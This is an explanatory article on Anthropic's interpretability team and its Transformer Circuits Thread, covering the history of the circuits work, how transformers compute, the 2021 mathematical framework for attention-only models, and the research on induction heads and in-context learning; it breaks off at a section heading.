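# Anthropic's Interpretability Team and the Transformer Circuits Thread

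## The team, its founding in 2021 and the concepts it works with

Anthropic's interpretability team is a research group at the San Francisco company that makes the Claude language models. A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this through training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the predictions are good, rather than by following rules that people wrote. The people who train it cannot tell just by looking at those numbers why it answers as it does. On its *Research* page, Anthropic describes the team's job as studying how large language models work internally "as a foundation for AI safety".

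Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out the computations inside it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read.

Since December 2021 the team has published most of its work on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread (the Thread, for short). RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automatic relay of the site's feed, lists 54 items up to July 2026. Nineteen are "Circuits Updates", mostly bundles of short notes, and the rest include long papers, essays, exercises and software. The name combines the transformer, the type of network behind these language models, with the "Circuits thread", a series of articles on image models that began before Anthropic existed. On the site's home page,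 the team credits that series as its inspiration. The team built its own site because Distill, the online journal that ran the series, had gone on hiatus.

### The Circuits articles on image models

Chris Olah, who led the series, had worked on interpreting neural networks first at Google and then at OpenAI, as Olah's co-founder Dario Amodei recounts in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. At OpenAI, Olah belonged to the Clarity team. Six of its researchers opened the series with an essay in March 2020, and eight more articles followed by April 2021. The articles examined InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons. Distill described that number as large but still manageable for a group willing to study the model neuron by neuron.

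A neuron in such a model takes the outputs of neurons in the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results. It passes on the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The weights stay the same once training ends, but the outputs, which researchers call activations, change with every image. Researchers can look at the activations to learn what a neuron responds to, and at the weights to learn how it comes to respond that way.

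In the opening essay, *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they called speculative and deliberately stated strongly. They pointed to the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839 and got the third badly wrong.

The first claim is that features are the basic units of a neural network. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a particular angle, which certain neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 detect. Each feature is claimed to correspond to a direction in the activations, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer or, in the simplest case, one neuron. The evidence for the curve detectors is quite thorough. The researchers generated images that made the neurons fire as strongly as possible, and got curves. They checked which photographs made the neurons fire, tested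 them on drawn curves of many angles and bends, and rotated the photographs to see the detectors for other angles fire in turn. They also worked out from the weights how the neurons detect curves, then set all the weights by hand to carry out the same method, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the real ones. A mistaken explanation would be least likely to pass that last test. The researchers acknowledged that some other, rare stimulus might also make the neurons fire.

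The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits. A circuit is a set of features, and the connections between them, that together carry out a computation. In InceptionV1, for example, a neuron that detects cars uses earlier features that detect windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. Olah and colleagues argued that a claim about a circuit can be refuted, unlike most claims about whole networks, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit one of its weights.

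The third claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks. The researchers had seen curve detectors, and neurons that respond where fine detail meets coarse, in four image models of different design, but they called this evidence anecdotal. They thought the other two claims could be true without universality, but that if features and circuits differed from network to network, researchers would have to pick a few important models and study each one from scratch.

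Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons make circuits hard to read, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections. "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" suggests that networks may mix features together to store more of them than they have neurons, and calls this superposition.

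### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Olah and Amodei left OpenAI with others to start Anthropic in 2021. According to Amodei, the founders made interpretability a central part of the company's direction and shifted the research from images to language. They spent the first year on the mathematics and software this required.

Most of the Clarity team did not join the new team at the start. Six people wrote *Zoom In*, and only Olah is also an author of the new team's first paper, published in December 2021. Two of the others, Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, appear in its acknowledgments. A third, Shan Carter, was at Anthropic by April 2024.

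The paper has 25 authors, but Olah, Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson and Neel Nanda were the core researchers. The contributions statement by Elhage and colleagues gives examples of each person's work. Olsson characterised dozens of neurons and attention heads, an approach typical of Distill. Elhage found signs that some neurons clear out information left by earlier layers, and created Garcon, the tool the team uses to examine the insides of models of any size. Nanda worked on how attention heads combine. Olah developed the basic ideas and led the project. Many of the other authors had built the systems that trained Anthropic's models, which the research depended on.

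Figures for the team's growth are scarce. In the April 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates* (Anthropic, 2024), the team said it had 17 members and had hired ten people during 2023. It guessed that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability anywhere, which would have put about a third of them at Anthropic. The team's main groups then worked on dictionary learning (a way of extracting features), attention and circuits. A year later, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) listed 27 authors, which suggests further growth, though the list may not match the team's membership. Olah is the only one of the original four on it.

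Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, a job advert that was online in January 2026, names Olah as research lead. The manager handles execution, hiring and careers, in partnership with a research lead who has no management duties. The team's latest statement of direction is *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December 2026 by team member Jack Lindsey. Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had historically aimed to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components, and that over the past year its priorities had moved towards work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

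### How a transformer works

A transformer begins by splitting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token, a step called embedding. The vector may have hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

From here on the model keeps one vector at each position in the text and adds to it as it goes. Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream. No layer replaces what is in it. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in, so that at any depth the vector at a given position is a plain sum:

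*residual stream = embedding + everything the attention heads have written there + everything the MLP layers have written there*

Attention layers and MLP layers alternate. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an old name for a simple neural network. GPT-3, a large model OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information from one position to another. For the current token, a head scores that token and every earlier one, then turns the scores into shares that add up to one. It takes information from the streams at those positions, in proportion to the shares, and adds it to the stream at the current position. One common kind of head attends to the previous token. Different weights determine where a head reads and what it copies, and the team's algebra of attention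 heads starts from that separation.

An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by a set of weights to get the values of its neurons, and it typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. It then applies a fixed non-linear function to each value and uses a second set of weights to add the results back into the stream. These neurons are the part of a transformer most similar to the neurons in InceptionV1.

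After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix, the unembedding, which gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability, so after "Barack" the logit for "Obama" should be large. The system picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

Language models, like image models, have both weights and activations. The weights include the embedding table, the matrices inside attention heads and MLP layers, and the unembedding, and they stay the same for every input. The residual stream, attention patterns, neuron values and logits are activations, which the model computes anew each time.

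### Ablation and steering

A model's activations may be strong along a particular direction whenever a text mentions bridges, even if the model doesn't use that direction for anything. To test whether the model uses it, researchers interfere with the model while it runs.

Ablation means removing a component or a representation to see what the model can no longer do. In Anthropic's April 2024 update, Lindsey set individual features to zero in a small four-layer transformer and measured how much worse its predictions became. Almost any disturbance will hurt predictions somewhat, so Lindsey compared the damage with that from other changes, including random ones. The features mattered significantly more than chance would explain, although Lindsey called the results preliminary.

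Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. The best-known case is "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude in which the team amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Amodei describes how the model then brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. Researchers use steering to test whether a feature can cause a behaviour, and ablation to test whether the behaviour depends on that feature.

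### Why language models were a new problem

The Distill researchers had an advantage in studying InceptionV1 because it is a convolutional network. Each neuron takes input from a small patch of the layer below, say five positions by five, and each weight belongs to a fixed place in that patch. Someone who lays out the weights between two curve detectors as a grid can see a curve in them.

The convolutional image models studied in the Distill work have no attention heads. Where a head reads from depends on the text, so there is no fixed grid of positions to lay out. Elhage and colleagues studied attention on its own partly because it raised challenges that the Distill work had not faced. In an appendix, however, they show that attention generalises convolution. A head that always reads from one token back does exactly what a convolution weight does for that offset, while a head that reads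 from the most recent verb, wherever it is, resembles a convolution weight only loosely.

The residual stream, through which all layers communicate, was also hard to interpret. It has few dimensions for the amount of information it has to carry. In a 50-layer transformer whose MLP layers each have four neurons per dimension of the stream, there are 100 neurons per dimension before the midpoint and another 100 after it. The individual numbers in the stream also have no obvious meaning. Rotating the entire space and adjusting the weights to match would produce a model that behaves identically, so in theory there is no reason to expect the 500th number, for example, to represent anything in particular.

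MLP neurons looked more promising, since their non-linear function should encourage features to line up with single neurons, but the team made little progress with them. Neurons about 5% of the way through a model often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings, but it was much harder even to form a hypothesis about the others. Amodei recalls that the vast majority were an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. Neurons like the cat-and-car neuron now seemed to be the normal case. Elhage and colleagues therefore left out MLP layers for most of their first paper and studied attention-only transformers of at most two layers. They called their lack of progress on MLP layers a major weakness of the work.

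## Reverse-engineering small attention-only transformers, 2021

In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues reverse-engineered attention-only transformers with zero, one and two layers. Such models are not very good at predicting text. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes them as toy models for practising interpretability and for finding circuits that might also appear in larger models. Their advantage is that nearly every step is a matrix multiplication, so a researcher can multiply the matrices together to see how each token in a text raises or lowers the chance of each possible next token.

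### What the team left out

Leaving out the MLP layers was by far the biggest simplification. It made exact analysis possible because an MLP layer's non-linear function prevents the weights before it from being merged with the weights after it.

The team also left out biases and layer normalisation, which it thought mattered much less. Biases are constants that a layer adds to its results. A model without biases can produce the same results if one dimension of its vectors always equals one, because the weights on that dimension then act as constants.

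Layer normalisation rescales each vector before it enters a layer, which makes training more stable. Most of the operation is the same for every input, so it can be merged into the neighbouring weights. The remaining step divides the whole vector by its spread, a single number that differs from vector to vector, so the analysis is exact apart from that scaling.

Most of the models had 12 heads per layer. Each head worked with vectors of 64 numbers, and the residual stream had 768 dimensions. The vocabulary was about 50,000 tokens.

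### Two circuits in every head

Code for an attention layer usually stacks the results of all the heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into blocks, one per head, and showed that multiplying each head's result by its own block and adding each product to the residual stream separately gives the same output. Researchers can therefore study the heads one at a time.

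Each head has four matrices, Q, K, V and O. Q turns the vector at the current position into a "query", and K turns the vector at each position into a "key". Multiplying the query by a key gives the score for that key's position, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares. V turns the vector at each position into a "value". The head averages the values, weighted by the shares, and O converts the average into a vector that the head adds to the stream.

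If x(i) is the residual stream at position i, and A(i, j) is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, then:

*score(i, j) = x(i)ᵀ QᵀK x(j)*

*output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · OV x(j)*

The small ᵀ means the matrix's rows and columns are swapped, and Σⱼ means a sum over the current position and all earlier ones. The matrices appear only in pairs. The product QᵀK, which the team calls the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The product OV, called the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from there and how that changes the stream.

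Nanda explains why the products are better to study than the separate matrices. Doubling every number in V and halving every number in O would double the values but leave the head's behavior unchanged, so the size of the values has no meaning in itself.

The two circuits can be studied separately. A researcher can run a model once and record where every head attends, then run it again and force the heads to attend to the same places. With attention fixed, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens, and only the OV circuits are left to explain.

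### Models with no layers and one layer

A model with no layers looks up the current token's vector and converts it straight into logits. If t(i) stands for the token at position i, E for the embedding matrix and U for the unembedding matrix, the whole model is:

*logits(i) = UE t(i)*

The model has no information about earlier tokens, so at best it can learn bigram statistics, meaning how often one token follows another.

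A one-layer model adds the output of its heads to the stream before the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues multiplied this out into a sum, a step they call path expansion:

*logits(i) = UE t(i) + Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(i, j) · U OₕVₕ E t(j)*

Here h runs over the heads. Each term follows one path through the model from an input token to the logits. The first term is the direct path, which skips the heads and can only affect bigram statistics. In every other term, a head moves information from the token at position j to position i, and the unembedding turns it into a change in the logits. The team noted that Dong and colleagues had already derived the same algebraic structure, and saw its own contribution as using this kind of mathematics to reverse-engineer models.

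Path expansion gives two tables for each head. One, EᵀQᵀKE, lists how strongly each token attends to every other token. The other, UOVE, lists how attending to a token changes the logit of every next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

The two tables combine to give what the team calls skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token and the current token together make some next token more likely. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", a head may raise the logit of "mind". Some skip-trigrams only make sense with outside knowledge. One head raised the logit of "nes" when the current token was "K" and "Israel" had appeared earlier, because Israel's parliament is the Knesset.

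Many skip-trigrams copy an earlier token. The heads responsible attend mostly to tokens that could plausibly follow the current one, and make those tokens more likely to come next. Some heads partly specialise in names that the tokeniser splits. "Ralph" is usually one token after a space, but without a space it may become "R" and "alph". When the current token is "R", such a head attends to an earlier "Ralph" and raises the logit of "alph".

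The separation between the two circuits also causes some mistakes. Suppose one head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". Once the head attends to "keep", its OV circuit has the same effect whether the current token is "in" or "at", so it also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found errors like this. They could predict the errors from the weights, though the errors would baffle someone who saw only the model's outputs. The team did not measure how much the errors hurt the model's performance. A model can avoid them by handling the two phrases in different heads, as Nanda notes.

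Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of one-layer models to understanding a large database. They knew what every entry meant and how the model used it, but there were far too many entries for anyone to hold in their head. The comparison is slightly generous because the entries are not independent. Attention shares add up to one, so if "in" attends strongly to some other word, less attention is left for "keep" and the boost to "mind" shrinks. A list of skip-trigrams leaves out this effect. The team mentioned in a footnote that the shares depend on all the earlier tokens, but did not pursue the point.

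### A test for copying

Nobody can read billions of entries, so the team used eigenvalues as a single measure of whether a head copies. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only scales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For the table UOVE, an eigenvector is a weighted combination of tokens. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to those tokens raises the logits of the same tokens. The combination might be broad, such as all plural words, or narrow, such as different capitalisations of one word.

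A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had eigenvalues positive enough for the team to class them as significantly copying. This matched what the researchers saw when they inspected the tables by hand.

Positive eigenvalues are good evidence of copying, but they don't prove it. The eigenvalues add up to the same total as the table's diagonal, which holds each token's effect on its own logit. A positive total means that tokens make themselves more likely on average, but a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens less likely to repeat. The other measures the team tried, including the diagonal itself, also pointed to copying, but none gave a fully reliable definition of it.

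### How heads in two layers combine

In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use what heads in the first layer have written to the stream. The team calls this composition, and distinguishes three kinds according to which of the second head's inputs is affected. Nanda's glossary illustrates them with the phrase "The Eiffel Tower is located in":

| Kind | What the earlier output changes | Example |
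|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | The query, and so what the current position attends to | An earlier component has marked "in" as a place where a location should come next |
| K-composition | The key, and so which positions attract attention | An earlier component has marked "Tower" as the end of a name |
| V-composition | The value, and so what the head copies | An earlier component has added "is in Paris" to the stream at "Tower", and the head moves it to "in" |

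Q- and K-composition let a model attend in ways that depend on context. V-composition only chains two movements of information, so the two heads involved act like one extra head, which the team calls a virtual attention head. In a set of exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread, readers build one by hand. Two heads that each attend to the previous token can together copy information from two tokens earlier, using only an eighth of their capacity.

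In the path expansion of a two-layer model, virtual heads are the paths through two heads. Elhage and colleagues used a form of ablation to test whether these paths mattered. They recorded where the heads attended and kept this fixed in all later runs. They then measured the model's error with only the direct path, with paths through at most one head, and with paths through two heads. The paths through two heads made little difference. The team concluded that research on this model should focus on the direct path and on individual heads, especially those in the second layer. They thought virtual heads might matter more in larger models, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers.

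Holding the attention constant also held constant any effects of Q- and K-composition, so the team measured those separately. It checked how much each second-layer head reads from the directions that each first-layer head writes to, compared with random matrices. The only strong connection in the original diagram was K-composition between a first-layer head that mainly attends to the previous token and several second-layer heads.

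That diagram was partly wrong because of a bug in the team's software. The team had sped up a calculation by reordering a product of matrices, which is valid for eigenvalues but not for the measure of size they were using. The faulty measure happened to respond strongly to one kind of K-composition and hide the others. The corrected diagram still shows the main connection, but it also shows two of the second-layer heads using a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

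### The induction circuit on a repeated name

The second-layer heads in that diagram are induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next again. Given the text "Harry Potter slept. Harry", it predicts "Potter" because "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier.

A one-layer model can't do this in general. When a first-layer head runs, the vector at "Potter" represents only that token, not the "Harry" before it. A head can learn from the training data that "Potter" often follows "Harry", but that doesn't help with names that aren't in that data.

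In the first step, a previous-token head in layer one of a two-layer model adds information about the preceding token at each position. At "Potter", for example, it adds something equivalent to "the previous token was Harry".

In layer two, the induction head at the final "Harry" forms a query from the current token. Its QK circuit gives a high score to any position where the previous-token head has written "the previous token was Harry". This is K-composition, since the key depends on the output of an earlier head. The table below uses invented scores to show the effect. The team's models place a special marker at the start of every text, and induction heads attend to it when there is no match, so the marker gets a moderate score.

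| Token | What the previous-token head has added | Score from the final "Harry" | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start marker) | nothing useful | 4 | 1.8% |
| Harry | previous token: start marker | 0 | under 0.1% |
| Potter | previous token: Harry | 8 | 98.1% |
| slept | previous token: Potter | 0 | under 0.1% |
| . | previous token: slept | 0 | under 0.1% |
| Harry | previous token: full stop | 0 | under 0.1% |

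Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so a position with a four-point lead gets nearly all the attention. The induction head's OV circuit then copies the token at that position, "Potter", by raising its logit at the final position. If the last token were "Ron" instead, no position would match, so the start marker would get about 92% of the attention and the head would add almost nothing.

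At each position, the head's key depends on what the previous-token head wrote there, while its value depends on the token itself.

In the algebra, the important part of the induction head's score is:

*score(i, j) ≈ t(i)ᵀ M t(j − 1), where M = Eᵀ (QᵀK)ᵢₙ𝒹 (OV)ₚᵣₑᵥ E*

The labels mark which matrices belong to the induction head and which to the previous-token head. The j − 1 appears because the previous-token head has moved information forward by one position. If M gives high values to pairs of identical tokens, the score is high whenever the current token matches the one just before position j.

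Elhage and colleagues tested this account in two ways. First, they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which tokens usually go together doesn't help on such text, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. Second, they applied their eigenvalue test to both halves of the mechanism, the matching in the QK circuit and the copying in the OV circuit. All the induction heads scored extremely high on both. The researchers had chosen these heads partly for their strong K-composition, but they argued that this didn't make the test circular, because strong composition could just as well have had negative eigenvalues and the selection didn't favour heads that copy.

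Models that store each token's position in the residual stream can form induction heads in another way. A first-layer head attends to the earlier "Harry" and copies its position to the current token. The second-layer head then uses that position in its query to attend to the token one place later, which is Q-composition. The team's own models could not use this method because they add position information only when computing queries and keys, not to the stream. The exercises on the Thread also cover this version.

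The circuit also shows how attention patterns can mislead. Someone who looked only at where the induction head attends would correctly see that it copies "Potter" from earlier in the text. But they would not see how it found the word, and would probably miss what the previous-token head does. Elhage and colleagues offered this as a concrete example in a long-running dispute over whether attention patterns explain a model's output.

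The team reported that large models also contain many induction heads, built mainly through K-composition with a previous-token head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined the broader claim that these heads drive much of a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

### What the method could not reach

MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, and path expansion cannot multiply through them. The method could explain less than the remaining third, because many attention heads read from MLP layers or write information that MLP layers use. Elhage and colleagues worked out part of the algebra for a one-layer model with an MLP. They could calculate from the weights how each token raises or lowers a neuron's activation, and how that neuron affects the logits. But this helps only if someone can say what the neuron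 represents, and the team could not do that for most neurons.

Treating each head as a unit also proved questionable. In *Further investigation of attention superposition*, Jermyn, Olah and Conerly designed a task that called for five heads, each with its own job, and trained a model with fewer heads to do it. The model's solution strongly resembled the way networks pack many features into too few neurons. If real models do this too, jobs may be spread over several heads, with each head doing parts of several jobs.

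### Later revisions

A few dimensions of the residual stream have far larger values than the rest, although the framework implies that rotating the stream makes no difference and so no dimension should stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found this in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such dimensions out of 1,280. They ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes. Rotating a trained model's residual stream barely changed its performance, so the framework was right about what the model computes. They mainly suspected Adam, the standard algorithm for updating weights during training, which treats each weight separately. A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this by reporting that the effect disappeared in a small model trained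 with a simpler algorithm.

Olah returned to the framework itself in the July 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. In 2021 the team had no way of extracting features from superposition, so it had described heads through eigenvalues. Olah now described them through features, using three related kinds. If X is a feature for some property of the current token, prev(X) means that the previous token had that property, and say(X) makes the model produce a token that has it. The parts of the induction circuit then become:

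- A copying head turns X into say(X).
- A previous-token head turns X into prev(X).
- An induction head at a token with feature X attends to positions with prev(X). It then copies whatever feature it finds there, turning Y into say(Y).

This also explains why the eigenvalue test worked. In a small model, the embeddings are close to a set of simple features, one for each token, and the unembeddings are close to the matching "say" features. The matrix UOVE therefore shows how strongly each token X leads to each say(Y). In a copying head, most of the weight is on the diagonal, where X and Y are the same token, and such a matrix has positive eigenvalues. The same reasoning applies to the matching step in induction heads.

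Olah's version also covers longer matches. If the current token is "Harry" and the previous token is "Mr", an induction head can favour a position that comes after "Mr Harry" over one that comes after "Harry" alone. In the 2021 paper, the team had already said that induction heads could be more complicated than the minimal version, and the corrected diagram also suggested this. The 2025 note is a restatement with no new experiments, and the team asked readers to treat it like an informal talk at a lab meeting. In the same month, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) used interactions between features to explain attention patterns and added the results to the team's attribution graphs, which trace how a model reaches a single answer.

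## Induction heads and in-context learning, 2022

Language models usually predict the later parts of a text better than the beginning, because they have more context to go on. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it involves no change to the model's weights. In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that most in-context learning, in large transformers as well as small ones, comes from induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next.

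The hypothesis also covers approximate matching and copying. An induction head might find earlier text that only resembles the current text and predict something similar to what followed it. The team called its evidence preliminary and indirect, and published it partly to encourage other researchers to report inconclusive evidence.

### What the team measured

Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, where a prompt gives a few worked examples of a task and the model has to do the next one. Olsson and colleagues used it to mean the general fall in loss as a text goes on. This definition didn't require them to choose particular tasks, but they acknowledged that it also didn't isolate particular abilities. Much of the later disagreement comes from this choice of definition.

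Loss measures how badly a model predicts a token. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, and its unit is the nat. The team averaged the loss at two positions over many texts and subtracted:

*in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50*

If the average loss is 2.9 nats at token 50 and 2.5 nats at token 500, the score is −0.4. These losses correspond to giving the correct token a probability of 5.5% at token 50 and 8.2% at token 500, which is about one and a half times as high. The scores below leave out the minus sign.

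The team's analysis of weights didn't extend to models with MLP layers, so it instead defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. To count as an induction head, a head has to attend to the tokens that induction would predict (prefix matching) and raise their logits (copying).

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers. Twenty-four were small models with one to six layers, some with MLP layers and some without, including a second set that the team trained only on books. Six were full-scale models with between 13 million and 13 billion parameters. The team used the other four in an experiment with an altered architecture.

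The team made six arguments and graded each one separately for different model sizes. The grades below are for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. A dash means the team gave no grade.

| Argument | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads and the score change together during training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
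| Altering the architecture shifts the change | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads reduces the score | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | – |
| The same heads match loosely similar text | – | – | Plausibility |
| The mechanism ought to produce in-context learning | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones | – | – | Analogy |

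The team rated its best evidence for the weaker claim, that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning, as strong for both kinds of small model and medium for large models.

### A sudden change early in training

In every model with more than one layer, the in-context learning score changed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. It was below 0.15 nats before this window and stayed at about 0.4 nats from then until training ended. For large models, the window came perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve, which otherwise flattens steadily, had a visible bump. One-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads, had no bump and never developed much in-context learning.

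The team called this a phase change, by analogy with melting ice. They compared the models' predictions from before and after the change on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book to see what the models had learned. Most of the differences involved repetition, and they included both gains and errors that induction heads would produce. The models got much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", which appears several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

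This is still only a correlation, and Olsson and colleagues discussed several ways it could mislead. They had just 14 or 15 snapshots of each full-scale model, so two changes could easily seem simultaneous. The two changes might also have a common cause. If models learn at this point to combine heads from different layers, induction heads and other useful mechanisms could appear together. A constant score also doesn't prove that the mechanism stays the same. The loss at token 50 keeps falling during training, and a further drop of 0.4 nats is probably harder to achieve from a lower starting point.

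In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider found that a simple equation using batch size and context size predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size. They also found that whether the heads form depends strongly on how often and how reliably pairs of tokens repeat in the training data.

### Altering the architecture

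A normal induction head needs an earlier head to tell it which token came before each position. The team trained models that didn't need this help. In these "smeared key" models, each head's key at position j is a mixture of the keys for that token and the one before:

*new key(j) = s · key(j) + (1 − s) · key(j − 1)*

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. In "Harry Potter", the key at "Potter" now contains some information about "Harry", so a single layer is enough for induction.

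If induction heads drive the phase change, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through it, and they did. Two-layer models with smeared keys went through it earlier than usual. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers intervened, but they built such models with only one and two layers. They concluded that induction heads are the minimum a transformer needs for a large gain in in-context learning. Larger models could also have other mechanisms.

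*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes a related experiment with models of 1.7 billion parameters. Models with a built-in copying component copied better than ordinary models and formed 4 induction heads instead of 13 to 15. The need to copy therefore seems to be a large part of why induction heads form, though the experiment doesn't show what else the heads do.

### Removing the heads

The strongest evidence came from ablation experiments, in which the researchers removed one head's output at a time, held all attention patterns at their normal values, and measured the change in the in-context learning score. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads.

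The method suits these models because only their heads can bring in earlier context, and the heads' contributions to the logits are very nearly additive. MLP layers complicate this because a neuron might use two heads but need only one, so removing either head would do little damage. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) illustrates the problem in eight small open models. Removing the top induction head reduced in-context copying, but removing the MLP layer at the same depth did comparable or greater damage. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing the head reduced copying by 1.41, and removing the MLP layer reduced it by 2.16.

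The score also behaved oddly in Olsson and colleagues' own ablations, where removing most of the other heads increased it. They attributed this to tokens that can be predicted from either context or general knowledge of language. When a model loses some of that knowledge, context contributes more to predicting those tokens, so the score rises even though the model has become worse.

The team did not run ablations on its full-scale models. Larger models have more heads to remove and each run takes more computation, so the team estimated that ablating a model a thousand times bigger would take about ten thousand times as much. The claim about large models therefore lacked the kind of evidence that was most convincing for small ones.

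### Heads that match loosely similar text

The team looked in large models for induction heads that did more than copy, and found some in its 13-billion-parameter model. One head passed the test on random tokens but also helped translate between English, French and German. As the model translated, the head attended to the word in the earlier sentence that came next in the translation, even where the word order differed.

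Another head handled a made-up classification task. Each line of the prompt paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number that depended on the pair of categories, such as "April frog: 0" or "blue pear: 3". When predicting a number, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same pair of categories. Attention spread evenly over the earlier lines would have put about 25% there.

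The researchers picked out these few examples, so the examples show that induction heads can do such things but not how much of in-context learning works this way. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined the matching itself. They found that induction heads in the early layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. In a poem, one head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It matches a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound, then copies the line break as a literal induction head would. They also found heads that match translations, opposites, positions in lists, and family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

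### From small models to large ones

The fifth argument is based on how induction heads work. They act like a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar past case and predicts the same outcome. Such methods improve with more cases, so a model with induction heads should predict better as a text gets longer. Two-layer attention-only models also have no other obvious mechanism that would explain this improvement. They have simple copying heads, but so do one-layer models, which gain little from context.

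Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the mechanism in similar two-layer models, and Olsson and colleagues published the results with their paper. Scherlis replaced the attention pattern of a previous-token head with one that attended only to the previous token. This recovered 99% of the loss that removing the head would have caused. A simple rule for the induction head recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's effect was still unexplained, even in such a small model.

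The circuit in a large model is more complicated. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt". The heads that retrieve "Sally" attend partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts or uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from what these heads could match, the model stopped copying and predicted common names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of heads, and suspected that later heads compensate when earlier ones fail. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. Removing heads one at a time, as the team did in 2022, could miss much of what the heads do jointly.

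Induction heads may depend on more than a previous-token head. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in Qwen2.5 models, other heads identified which of several hidden patterns a sequence was following. Removing those heads made the induction heads attend to the wrong places more often.

The last of the six arguments is an extrapolation from small models to large ones. Large models go through the same change, with similar scores before and after, so the simplest explanation is that the mechanism is the same. Olsson and colleagues warned against extrapolating too confidently, since larger models could contain other mechanisms that combine several heads, and these might form at the same time as induction heads.

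The score probably misses much of what people value in in-context learning. Few-shot ability grows with model size, yet a tiny two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model both score about 0.4. The larger model predicts better throughout, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, which come before the range the score measures.

### Tests on few-shot tasks

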